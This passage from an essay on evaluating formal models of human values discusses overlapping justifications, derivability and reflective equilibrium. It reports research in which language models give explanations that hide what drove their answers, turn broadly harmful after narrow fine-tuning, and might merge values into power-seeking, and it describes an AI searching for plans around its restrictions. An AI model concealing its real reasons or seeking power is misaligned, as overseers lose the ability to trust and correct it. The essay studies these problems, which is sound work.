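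Zhi-Xuan was more sympathetic and thought the idea sounded good at a high level, but also found it too vague to discuss in detail. Zhi-Xuan wrote that anyone who wants to make progress has to "make some concrete hypothesis" about what kind of system values are. Zhi-Xuan's own hypothesis was contractualism, the view that AI systems should follow rules that the people affected would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote with Levine, Franklin and colleagues, has since developed this hypothesis. Q Home brought up dense justifications in response to the demand for a concrete hypothesis, arguing that researchers should ask what they want from a formal model before guessing at one.

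The two pieces of advice are compatible, because a property can guide the search for a hypothesis only once someone has stated it exactly. Q Home didn't state overlap exactly, and by 2025 had moved on to another idea. In comments from that year, Q Home argued that people can only care about things they can comprehend. An AI might therefore be able to avoid damaging human values without knowing exactly what they are.

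### Counting premises instead of reasons

The following measure of overlap is only an illustration, and Q Home is not responsible for it. The measure is the smallest number of premises that someone would have to remove to leave the verdict with no support. In symbols, if the justifications are the sets of premises J₁, J₂, … , Jₙ, the measure is

*m* = the size of the smallest set H that shares at least one premise with every Jᵢ

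Applying this to the paperclip case requires a decision about what each reason depends on. One plausible reading is:

| Reason against killing the requester | Premise it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| It gives them less than they asked for | The requester wants the paperclips |
| It destroys the reason for the task | The requester wants the paperclips |
| It destroys the paperclips' value | The requester wants the paperclips |
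| Objects aren't worth more than lives | People value lives above objects |
| Killing isn't an option in this type of task | Ordinary errands don't license killing |
| There is no return from it | Irreversible steps are best avoided |

Three of the six reasons depend on the same premise about what the requester wants, so removing that premise defeats all three. Each of the other three needs a separate removal. Defeating all six therefore takes four removals, so their measure is four.

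The difference matters if the requester stops wanting paperclips but the AI keeps making them. Killing the requester would then no longer give them less than they want, the task would already have lost its purpose, and the paperclips would have no value left to destroy. This change of mind removes half of the reasons but only one of the four premises.

The measure also depends on which premises the modeller treats as fixed. All six reasons assume that turning a person into paperclips kills them permanently. If the modeller lets that premise be removed, the measure falls from four to one. An AI could come to reject the premise, for example by believing that a brain scan lets it restore people later. On that belief, the requester could come back to collect the paperclips, and nothing irreversible would have happened. Modellers may overlook a premise like this because it seems too obvious to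 list, even though every reason relies on it.

Rewording is another problem. Adding "the requester would be disappointed" and "the order would go unfulfilled" to the list would raise the number of reasons to eight, but the measure would stay at four as long as the modeller noticed that both additions depend on what the requester wants. A modeller who instead splits that premise into "wants this many paperclips", "wants the task done" and "will use the paperclips" gets a measure of six from the original reasons. A reasonable test is whether one of these could be false while the others were true. Someone might want paperclips to resell rather than use, so this split isn't entirely artificial. Modellers will disagree about such cases and could give the same model different scores.

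### What a shared error does

Overlap is useful because premises can be wrong. If each of the four premises has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose there is also a shared source of error, with a probability of 0.02, that makes all four wrong together. The probability that the verdict loses all its support becomes

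0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201

or about 2 per cent, which is 200 times higher. Ten more premises exposed to the same shared error would leave the probability at about 2 per cent, while halving the shared error would roughly halve it. Four premises are still much better than one, because a single premise would now be wrong in almost 12 per cent of cases.

An AI system that learns all its premises from the same data could easily repeat an error across them. For example, the premises about wants, lives and errands all use the concept of a person. If the system's concept leaves out unconscious people, they all fail for a patient under anaesthetic. Demski mentioned the opposite mistake, in which a warped definition of "human" includes hostile aliens.

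Another commenter on Q Home's post noticed that a change in circumstances can make several justifications fail together. If an AI behaves well because it needs something from a market, it loses that reason when it no longer needs anything. Any other justification that depends on the AI's need to trade with people would fail at the same time, and a very capable system might need very little from them.

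Independence is harder to secure when the system is searching for ways around its own restrictions. In the invented numbers above, all four premises fail in one case in 10,000. If they fail at that rate across plans, an AI that considers a million plans would find about 100 that none of its four reasons rules out. If it picks the plan that yields the most paperclips, and the dangerous plans yield the most, it will probably pick one of those 100. The failure rate for a typical plan therefore understates the risk from the plan the AI chooses.

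### Robustness in science

Scientists guard against error in a similar way. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins observed that every model of a population simplifies something, so a result might come from the simplification rather than from nature. He recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify different things, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". A result that the models share probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

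The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), where he counted a thing or a result as robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He also warned that this independence can be only apparent. For example, several mathematical models agreed that natural selection between groups of animals must be weak, largely because they all assumed that migrants from all the groups mix in one pool before they found new groups. Mixing removes most of the differences between groups, which leaves selection little to act on.

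Counting reasons in the paperclip case would be the same error. Wimsatt's remedy for both is to trace each result back to its assumptions and see which assumptions recur.

Overlapping reasons are weaker evidence than agreeing scientific measurements in two ways. When independent methods of measuring a quantity give nearly the same number, the agreement is impressive because they could have given many other numbers. A verdict often has only two possible values, so six reasons can easily agree by chance. Scientists also normally report the methods that disagree, whereas someone who asks for reasons against killing the requester will receive only reasons against it. For a fair comparison, the model would have to list the reasons on both sides.

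Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among models shows little unless at least one of them is known to be accurate, because false models can share a false conclusion. The same is true of premises about values. When justifications overlap, a verdict can still be supported after some premises are rejected, but the overlap doesn't show that any of the premises is true.

### Well-supported bad verdicts

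A bad verdict can have several independent justifications. The criminal gang from the previous section might justify its rule against ever talking to the police by appealing to loyalty, fear of reprisals, past mistreatment by officers and the members' shared income. Any of these four premises could be false while the others were true, so the rule scores as high as the ban on killing the requester.

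Defenders of slavery in the United States likewise cited scripture, property law, the Southern economy and supposed racial differences. When critics refuted one argument, defenders could often rely on the others, which helped them maintain their verdict. Overlap makes a model's verdicts harder to change, which is an advantage only if the verdicts are right. If a model contains serious errors, designers may prefer verdicts that no longer hold once someone refutes a premise.

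X statements can also support the wrong verdict when applied too widely. One of Q Home's examples of a broken system was an AI that destroys things to repair them. A commenter pointed out that builders in a crowded city do something similar when they demolish an old building to make room for a new one. A model that treated all such destruction as a fault would forbid the new building, possibly for several reasons. Q Home replied that different tasks assume different types of system, and that the AI could ask a person when the type is unclear. That is sensible, but it again relies on human feedback to decide where a general statement applies.

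A verdict with only one justification isn't necessarily suspect. Ana might refuse to read her sister's diary only because it is private. If a model of her values also included the risk of getting caught, or the likelihood that the diary is dull, its justifications would overlap more but it wouldn't describe Ana any better. Some extra reasons make a model look worse. For example, most people would be alarmed if an assistant refrained from killing its user partly because it needed someone to receive paperclips.

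### Reasons invented after the verdict

Language models make it much easier to appear to satisfy this criterion. A chatbot can quickly list twenty reasons not to kill the person who wants paperclips. The reasons may be good but have had no effect on its verdict, in which case removing their premises wouldn't change what it does.

Experiments suggest this is a real problem. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and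 DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These rates may not hold for current models, which are much stronger.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 600 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whose lives to save. The models tended to appeal to duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but appealed more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. A designer could therefore measure different justifications for the same verdict depending on when the model explained itself. The shift doesn't reveal which reasons, if either, produced the verdict.

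People do this too. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of the moral opinions participants had just given. Most reversals went unnoticed, and 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one question. So a person's list of reasons isn't much safer as a source of justifications than a machine's.

Testers can check whether a verdict depends on a reason by removing the reason and seeing whether the verdict changes. When justifications overlap, an unchanged verdict is hard to interpret. A verdict with several real justifications should stay the same when any one of them is removed, so removing a redundant reason gives the same result as removing one that never supported the verdict. To tell these apart, testers have to remove reasons in combination.

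Suppose a system advises Ana to help her neighbour and gives four reasons: she promised, he has nobody else to help, he helped her last year, and she would enjoy the day. A tester can write 16 versions of the story, one for each combination of true and false reasons. If each reason alone is enough to outweigh the pay she would earn by working that day, the system should recommend helping in the 15 versions where at least one is true, and working in the version where all four are false. If it still recommends helping in that last version, something outside the list is supporting the advice. If it recommends working whenever the promise is missing, the advice to help depends only on the promise, and the system has one justification, however many it gives.

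The number of versions doubles with each additional premise, so ten premises would need 1,024. That is manageable for a language model, though the stories could not differ in any other way that matters. The paperclip case is much harder to test this way, because a story in which lives are worth less than paperclips is so strange that the system might respond to the strangeness.

### Candidates with and without overlap

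A utility function can contain overlapping justifications if it adds up separate terms. Suppose turning the requester into paperclips gains 5 for the paperclips and loses 8 for the frustrated request, 100 for the life and 20 for irreversibility. Each loss alone outweighs the gain, so reversing the verdict would require removing all three, and the measure is three. If there were instead six losses of 1 each, the total would still be negative, but removing any one would make the gain and losses equal. The verdict depends on all six losses, so they don't overlap and the measure is only one.

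If a system has learned a utility function as a single number for each outcome, the function has no separate terms to remove. It assigns "requester becomes paperclips" a low number, and an error in that number is enough to reverse the judgement. Sezener's reward programs have the same problem, because a program can compute the reward in any way and needn't contain anything people would recognise as a premise.

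In a ranked list of rules, lower rules can serve as backups. Ana's list says to endanger nobody, keep promises and earn more, in that order. Without the rule about promises, she would go to work instead of helping, so the measure for helping is one. If she adds a rule about helping people in need just above the one about earning, she would still help without the rule about promises, and the measure rises to two. Agreed norms can overlap in the same way when several of them forbid the same act. Values in a moral graph can also overlap by recommending the same choice, but the graph's designers would need to check whether the same few participants had contributed all of them.

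Schwartz's taxonomy doesn't produce verdicts by itself, so the measure doesn't apply to it. Sotala's model attaches feelings to concepts, and several concepts may make Ana uneasy about letting her neighbour down. If one bad experience caused all of that unease, the concepts would share a source of error.

Requiring overlapping justifications for every verdict would rule out accurate models of ordinary tastes. For example, a model doesn't need a second justification for the verdict that Ana likes the smell of rain. It makes more sense to require overlap only for verdicts where a mistake would be disastrous or permanent, such as those about killing people, and to check that the premises of those justifications don't depend on the same concept or data. For other verdicts, overlap should at most help choose between models that are otherwise equally good.

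## Derivability of values

Derivability is how easily someone could reconstruct one value from the others, so it protects a set of values when some go missing. Suppose the designers of a medical assistant list the values it should respect but forget privacy. If the list includes autonomy, a capable learner might still work out that patients don't want strangers reading their files, because it is hard to make your own choices while other people watch and judge them. Q Home, who proposed derivability, called it "recursive" and gave no formal definition. The same proposal included overlapping reasons, which protect a verdict when some of the premises behind it fail.

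### Five values and three rules

The definitions and numbers below are illustrations, and Q Home is not responsible for them. A model contains five values (autonomy, honesty, consent, privacy and beauty) and three rules.

1. Autonomy and honesty together give consent. A doctor who respects patients' choices and tells them the truth will ask before operating.
2. Consent gives autonomy. There is little point in asking permission unless the other person's choice matters.
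3. Autonomy gives privacy. People choose less freely when others watch them.

Let V be the full set of values. For any set S, let D(S) contain S and everything the rules produce from it, however many steps that takes. A value *v* is recoverable if it belongs to D(V − *v*), where V − *v* is the full set without *v*. A simple measure of derivability is then

*d* = number of recoverable values ÷ number of values

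| Value removed | Route back from the other four | Recovered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Consent gives autonomy | Yes |
| Honesty | None | No |
| Consent | Autonomy and honesty give consent | Yes |
| Privacy | Autonomy gives privacy | Yes |
| Beauty | None | No |

The model recovers three of the five, so *d* is 0.6.

A basis is a smallest set S for which D(S) = V. Any basis here must contain honesty and beauty, because no rule produces them. Those two produce nothing by themselves. Adding autonomy to them yields consent and privacy. Adding consent instead yields autonomy and then privacy, but adding only privacy yields nothing. The model therefore has two bases, {autonomy, honesty, beauty} and {consent, honesty, beauty}.

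The score of 0.6 slightly overstates the model's ability to recover missing values, because it assumes that only one is missing. When two are missing, the model can fully recover only two of the ten possible pairs: autonomy with privacy, and consent with privacy. If autonomy and consent are both missing, neither can be recovered, because each can be derived only from the other. The model will therefore help designers less when they overlook a whole area of ethics than when they forget a single value.

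If a model stores five values and two of them can be derived from the other three, its basis has three members, and a single deletion loses at most one value. Another model might store only one axiom, such as "promote human flourishing", and derive all five values from it. Its basis has only one member, but deleting that axiom removes all five values.

A model with a small basis doesn't have to be as fragile as the axiom model. Suppose five rules let us derive honesty from autonomy, consent from honesty, privacy from consent, beauty from privacy, and autonomy from beauty. Any one of these values would then be a basis, and if the other four were lost, they could all be derived again from it. These rules are implausible, but they show that the axiom model is fragile because its derivations run in only one direction.

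### Reduction, facts and short descriptions

A model can derive privacy from autonomy even if privacy also matters for its own sake. Ana may hate the thought of a stranger reading her diary even if it would never affect a choice she makes. Someone who reduces privacy to autonomy should be willing to give up privacy whenever autonomy doesn't depend on it, but someone who only uses autonomy to infer that Ana values privacy has no reason to. The claim that all values reduce to one is stronger still, and the five-value model doesn't support it because beauty can't be derived from any other value in the model.

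Each of the three rules starts from a value rather than from facts alone, so deriving them doesn't require crossing the gap between "is" and "ought". The derivations still rely on facts, though. The privacy rule assumes that people choose less freely when others watch them, so it would fail in a community where this isn't true, even if the members valued autonomy as much as anyone.

Derivability is also different from brevity. A short computer program can turn a ten-digit key into a long list of numbers that look random. The list has a short description, but someone without the key can't predict the hundredth number from the first 99. Conversely, a rule that derives consent from autonomy and honesty may need many pages to cover children, emergencies and unconscious patients. A model with that rule could be very long even though consent is easy to derive from its other values.

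### What a learner would gain

The strongest reason to want derivability is that people forget things when they list their values. A learner that can derive a missing value can add it, or at least ask about it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that people already infer one another's values in this way. For example, someone who sees Ana go back to a shop to return extra change will guess that she wouldn't open a neighbour's post.

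A learner might also need fewer examples if some values can be derived from others. If each value takes 200 labelled cases to learn, five values take 1,000 and a basis of three takes 600. Learning and checking the rules also takes cases, and three rules for two extra values could easily use up the 400 saved. The saving would be much larger in a model where a few general rules connected hundreds of values.

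Derivations can also reveal mistakes. Suppose a system trained on websites learns to treat ticking a box as consent. A definition of consent derived from autonomy and honesty would be more demanding, because people tick boxes without reading the text above them. Designers who notice the conflict would know to examine both definitions, though the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong.

### Values that nothing else implies

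All of these gains depend on values being closely enough related to one another, and many writers on AI safety doubt that they are. *Complexity of value*, a reference page that Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, argues that an AI system would need preferences containing a large amount of information to act well without consulting people further. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

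Attempts to derive one value on the list from another tend to work only in ordinary cases. Giving a person slightly more freedom often makes them happier, so a weak system that cares only about happiness might give people more freedom. A very powerful system would have ways to produce more happiness, such as making a huge number of brains as happy as possible, and these brains would not be free. The page recommends testing any claim that people want A only for the sake of B by looking for a third thing that would produce more B than A does.

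The page also describes people correcting an AI's idea of worthwhile happiness step by step, much as the designers in Soares's example patched loopholes. Each correction, such as requiring that relationships be real, adds something that didn't follow from the previous ones. If values mostly don't follow from one another, *d* is close to zero.

*Complexity of value* also argues by counting that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes have a description of 990 bytes or less. The true fraction is far smaller. But the argument applies to random strings, and human values aren't random. Evolution, upbringing and culture produced them, and such processes often leave regularities. Ordinary software can often compress English text, which isn't random either, to less than half its length.

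The thesis is about how long a complete description would be, so it allows some values to follow from others. It is a stronger objection when combined with the claim that value is fragile, which Soares also relied on. In the page's example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it, because the missing part required that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. The value that can't be recovered from the others in a model may be the most important one to include. In the five-value model, an assistant without honesty would ask patients for permission but lie about what it was for.

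The philosopher W. D. Ross gave an older argument for irreducible values in 1930. He listed seven basic kinds of duty: keeping promises, making up for wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would let you produce 1,001 units for someone else. If promises mattered only for the good they do, you ought to break this one. Ross thought it obvious that the extra unit alone isn't enough to justify breaking the promise.

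Ross still derived some duties from others. He based the duty not to lie on an implicit promise people make when they enter a conversation, and the duty to obey the law partly on gratitude and partly on an implicit promise. His view therefore counts against a model with only one basic duty, but it fits one that derives many duties from about seven basic ones.

### Ethics and geometry

A LessWrong contributor has rejected the idea that values are statements from which a reasoner can derive others. In geometry, a proof is valid however someone found it, so all the content is in the statements. The critic argued that ethics is different because nobody can separate what a person values from how the person thinks and where they live. In one story, which may not be true, a psychology class looked interested whenever the professor walked to the left of the room and bored when he walked to the right.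 By the end of term he was giving the entire lecture from the front left corner without having noticed. According to the critic, there is no right answer as to whether he valued attention, had come to prefer the corner, or just had a habit.

The critic concluded that a value consists of knowledge, ways of thinking and surroundings together. If a machine extracts a person's values as statements and applies better logic to them in a new environment, the results may no longer be that person's values. The critic also denied that any values are foundational. Values form a network that can settle into many stable arrangements, and anyone who picks some of them as axioms does so for convenience.

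The point about axioms is right but is a weak objection to derivability, because a network with no foundations can still support inferences from one part to another. The five-value model, for example, has two bases, and nothing in it makes autonomy more fundamental than consent.

The point about surroundings is more serious. The rule deriving privacy from autonomy made sense when watching someone took another person's time, but it is much less clear what it implies about a camera whose recordings nobody will ever look at. The critic held that the further an agent and its environment are from the human case, the more value systems are consistent with people's current values. This suggests trusting derivations in familiar situations and checking them with people in unfamiliar ones.

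*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) raises a related doubt about removing values one at a time, arguing that a single human value is not one concept, one plan or one piece of brain. For example, a person might feel a moment of warmth on seeing a friend without being drawn back into their old ways of spending time together. A whole friendship could conceivably regrow from that feeling, but people rarely work that way except when they fall in love. Deleting "friendship" from a model therefore tests the model, but may not correspond to anything that could happen to a person.

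### How derivations spread errors

Suppose each application of a rule has a 90% chance of preserving what people mean by a value, independently of the other applications. Recovering privacy from autonomy takes one step, so it has a 90% chance of success. Recovering it from consent takes two steps, which lowers the chance to 81%. In the circular model, starting from one value and reaching the last of the other four takes four steps, so the chance is about 66%, and it falls below 50% after seven steps.

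A mistaken starting value can also produce mistaken derived values, even when the derivation rules are sound. If a model defines autonomy as only the absence of physical force, it will derive a weak form of privacy, so an employer could read all of an employee's messages as long as it used no force. Circular rules make such a mistake harder to notice, because the weak definition of autonomy produces a weak definition of consent, which then appears to confirm the original definition.

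Richard Ngo describes a different danger in *Value systematization*. He uses this term for the process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism. Utilitarians, for instance, start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This gives them clear answers in hard cases but also leads them to some conclusions that most people reject.

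Ngo worries that an AI system could also systematise a mixture of good and bad values. A system that had learned to be curious, to seek more tools and to stockpile resources might unify these into the goal of gaining power over the world. Its decent values would then have less influence on what it does. He also gives benign examples, such as unifying obedience and human morality into the goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. He suspects that AI systems may systematise their values less than people do.

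Ngo points out that once an agent has unified all but one of its values, the remaining one is disproportionately complex, and further training may discard it. In the five-value model, the remaining value would probably be beauty. This risk is a reason not to reward a learner simply for having a small basis, because the easiest way to shrink a basis is to drop values that the others don't imply.

### Predicting values instead of deriving them

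A learner could use statistics instead of strict rules to infer one value from another. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 70 value autonomy highly, and 63 of those also value privacy highly. Of the other 30, 12 value privacy highly. If the learner knows only that Ana belongs to this group, it should assign a 75% probability to her valuing privacy highly. If it then learns that she values autonomy highly, it should raise that probability to 90%.

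This avoids several of the objections. Ross's duties could be irreducible and still be correlated, as height and weight are. Human values could also take a long time to describe even if each one predicted some of the others fairly well. And the learner doesn't have to treat any value as an axiom.

Predicting missing values from their correlations with known ones can still leave something out. If a model is missing ten values and predicts each with 90% accuracy, independently, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. The mistakes will also fall on people with unusual combinations of values, such as those who care about autonomy but not privacy. A critic on LessWrong further objected that the correlations reflect how people's values work in their present surroundings, so they give no information about how those values would extend to very different surroundings.

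Predictions about a person's values also lack detail. An assistant that knows Ana probably values privacy still doesn't know whether her sister is allowed to see her calendar. But the prediction is a good reason to ask Ana before sharing the calendar, and that may be its best use.

Schwartz's taxonomy is the best candidate for predicting a person's unknown values from their known ones. It treats security and self-direction as opposed, so someone who ranks one highly will probably rank the other lower. Sotala's model could predict that a person will like a new concept if it resembles others they have found rewarding. Edelman and colleagues' thick models record reasons, from which a learner could try to derive more values. Most of the other candidates do badly. If a rule about promises is deleted from a ranked list of three rules, the other two don't imply it. A utility function with no term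 for privacy doesn't show that one is missing. The links in a moral graph don't show that one value follows from another.

Like overlap, derivability is a poor filter, because it would reject models for including beauty or ordinary tastes. It works better as a score for the values whose absence would be dangerous.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Large language models can be used to test whether values are linked in a trained network. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors took safety-trained models and trained them further on a narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If a model's good habits were independent of one another, training it to write insecure code should not have changed its other habits.

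In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that models trained on matched control data in the original study did not show the effect. In their own tests, they asked eight harmless questions and collected 50 answers to each. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

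In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction they had linked to honesty before the bad training. Honesty rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, and misaligned answers fell to 24.2% or 20.8%, reversing up to half of that increase. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to recovering missing values from one that remains, although the direction may have encoded something broader than honesty, such as caution.

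One explanation is that a network learns to behave badly in general more easily than in just one area. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. The paper's own results are more mixed, with harmlessness scores that could range from 73 to 99 depending on the question. Training models on a chemistry forum's most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than training them on the most upvoted, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Since a good chemistry answer contains nothing malicious, part of the effect may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training.

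The links between values also seem to depend on how similar the prompts are to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the bad training data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and data, more distant prompts tended to get less evil answers after training (average rank correlation −0.73). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%. The language model that rated the answers agreed only moderately with human raters (correlation about 0.6), so individual scores are noisy.

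Li and colleagues also looked for a single internal direction for misalignment. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, but both were nearly unrelated to the direction from a model trained on insecure code. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If a single direction controlled goodness in general, removing either one should have reduced misalignment.

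Rao and colleagues found that apparent recovery can be misleading too. About 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to repair a misaligned model, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. The bad training also did little to change how the model handled openly harmful requests, so the model had not become harmful in general.

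Language models can link kinds of value that people judge separately. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences in which moral goodness and correct grammar varied independently. The correlation between ratings of the two was 0.05 for people but 0.46 for the model Qwen2.5 7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to an equally grammatical one about paying for clean water. In a second set of sentences, its ratings of moral and economic value had a correlation of 0.73, although the price of the objects mentioned had no bearing on the morality of the acts. A learner that used these links to infer a missing value could get it badly wrong.

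These experiments show that models trained on human writing learn connected habits of good and bad behaviour. This could be because people write about villains who are bad in several ways. A particular person's values may not be connected in the same way, since many people are honest but unkind. The links are also too coarse for a designer to derive specific values from general ones, because a model can learn to behave well in general without learning what consent requires when a patient is unconscious.

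### Is good a natural abstraction?

Some researchers think the connections between values reflect more than habits of writing. Good may be a natural abstraction, a concept that very different learners would converge on because the world makes it useful, as they might with "tree". If so, a system that had grasped it could in principle work out values that nobody had listed.

In *Dialogue*, a conversation from 2026, a researcher who goes by davidad argues that leading models have already gone from mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He cites emergent misalignment as evidence, reasoning that if narrow training in bad behaviour has broad effects, training in good behaviour should too. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments with insecure code and bad advice mostly tested training in bad behaviour, and the quick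 recovery that Rao and colleagues first saw was largely an effect of answer length.

Gabriel, the other speaker, denies that any human or machine has found such a concept. He points out that models still lie to their users. Davidad accepts this and says that models don't reliably act on the concept, just as a student who understands calculus still makes mistakes in an exam. Much of Davidad's confidence comes from long conversations with the models. Gabriel objects that spending hundreds of hours with any source changes what a person finds convincing. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning on his page ten years earlier, writing that an AI that produces correct moral answers with no apparent source has more likely learned to say what makes its programmers trust it.

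Gabriel also distrusts long derivations. He thinks people can reason for "a few logical steps at best" without checking against reality, which fits how quickly errors compound when each rule fails one time in ten. In an example from the conversation, Davidad says that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first weeks of pregnancy and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Gabriel disputes both claims, and neither derives an answer that the other has to accept.

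Gabriel and Davidad discuss what would count as proof. Gabriel says that if morality were like computing integrals, there would be an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems. He would also be impressed by reliable solutions to coordination problems and to disputes over issues such as euthanasia and prisons. Davidad replies that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, so the lack of a definition proves little. He predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will be gone by 2032.

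Comparing models trained in different ways would give an earlier indication. One commenter on the dialogue reported that older versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek gave more moralising answers about drug use when asked in Russian. If that is typical, models may be learning the dominant view in each language rather than one concept of good. Another commenter pointed out that a model may have an accurate concept of good without being motivated to act on it. For example, a system could perfectly infer how much someone values privacy from their other values and still read their messages.

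## Coherence with considered moral judgements

Moral philosophers usually test a theory by comparing it with the judgements people make when they think carefully about cases, and formal models can be tested the same way. A model coheres with someone's considered judgements if its verdicts match those judgements and its general principles account for them, once the person has had a chance to revise both the judgements and the principles. Suppose a model implies that Ana should slip a mood-lifting drug into her neighbour's tea because it would make him happier. If Ana thinks this over calmly and still finds it wrong, her judgement counts against the model.

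The chance to revise separates this criterion from psychological realism, because Ana may decide on reflection to discard some of her prejudices.

### What philosophers ask of a moral theory

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick set four conditions for accepting a moral principle as self-evident:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, and not just out of habit or respect for authority.
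3. It is consistent with the other principles that seem self-evident.
4. Other competent judges do not deny it.

Sidgwick concluded that the everyday rule "People should keep their promises" fails, because people agree on it only while it stays vague. He worked through cases where that agreement ends, such as promises obtained by fraud and promises that have become harmful because circumstances changed. He thought that a few more abstract principles passed, such as the principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view.

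A formal model can seem to meet the first condition without meeting it. For example, a utility function may give happiness a weight of 0.73 but leave unclear what counts as happiness. A computer can check the third condition, but people must check the second and fourth.

Mark Timmons gives a longer list in his textbook *Moral Theory* (2002), for judging whole theories. The failures in the last column are illustrations.

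| Desideratum | What a theory should offer | A formal model that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Verdicts that don't contradict one another | Two rules of equal rank, one requiring what the other forbids |
| Determinacy | Verdicts in a wide range of cases | A taxonomy without weights |
| Applicability | Verdicts people can reach with the information they have | A utility function that needs everyone's happiness for the next century |
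| Intuitive appeal | A picture of morality that makes sense to people | A rule that ranks actions by the alphabet |
| Internal support | Principles that imply considered moral judgements | A function that lets Ana break any promise for enough money |
| Explanatory power | Reasons why actions are right or wrong | A learned score that is low for murder, with no reason attached |
| External support | Fit with well-supported views outside ethics | A theory of blame that ignores what psychologists know about compulsion |

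Determinacy conflicts with expressive range. A model that leaves Ana's two careers unranked gives fewer verdicts, but if neither career is better, ranking one above the other would be a mistake. Internal support is closest to this section's criterion, coherence with considered moral judgements. But internal support alone doesn't settle what to do when an attractive principle contradicts a firm judgement, since either could be wrong.

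### From Goodman to Daniels

Nelson Goodman proposed an answer to that problem in the 1950s, while writing about how to justify rules of inference in logic. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) recounts his proposal that people should give up a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they can't part with. The reasoning is circular, but Goodman thought the agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed.

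John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. He allowed only considered judgements as inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up his conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. If Ana decides what she owes her neighbour while her employer is on the phone offering double pay, she may know all the facts and still lack the desire to decide correctly, because she stands to gain from one of the answers. Rawls would also exclude judgements that a person has little confidence in.

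A narrow equilibrium fits principles to the initial judgements and allows only small corrections. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed in detail. In a wide equilibrium, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but Rawls doubted anyone could do this.

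Daniels also required background theories to rest at least partly on grounds other than the moral judgements that the principles are meant to fit. Suppose someone judges that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle that guarantees everyone a minimum. They then support the principle with the theories that people should not be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If their only reason for the second theory is the original judgement, the theories add no support to the principle. The paperclip case had the same fault, because its three reasons depended on one premise.

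A formal model has to give a person's initial moral judgements a numerical weight, and philosophers disagree about how much these judgements should count. Catherine Elgin presumes in their favour. Michael DePaul allows something closer to a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons most of their earlier moral beliefs.

### Positions, arguments and three measures

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) try to answer the complaint that the method is only a metaphor. They begin with a fixed pool containing sentences about a topic and their negations. Arguments link the sentences, so accepting some commits a person to others. A position is any set of sentences from the pool.

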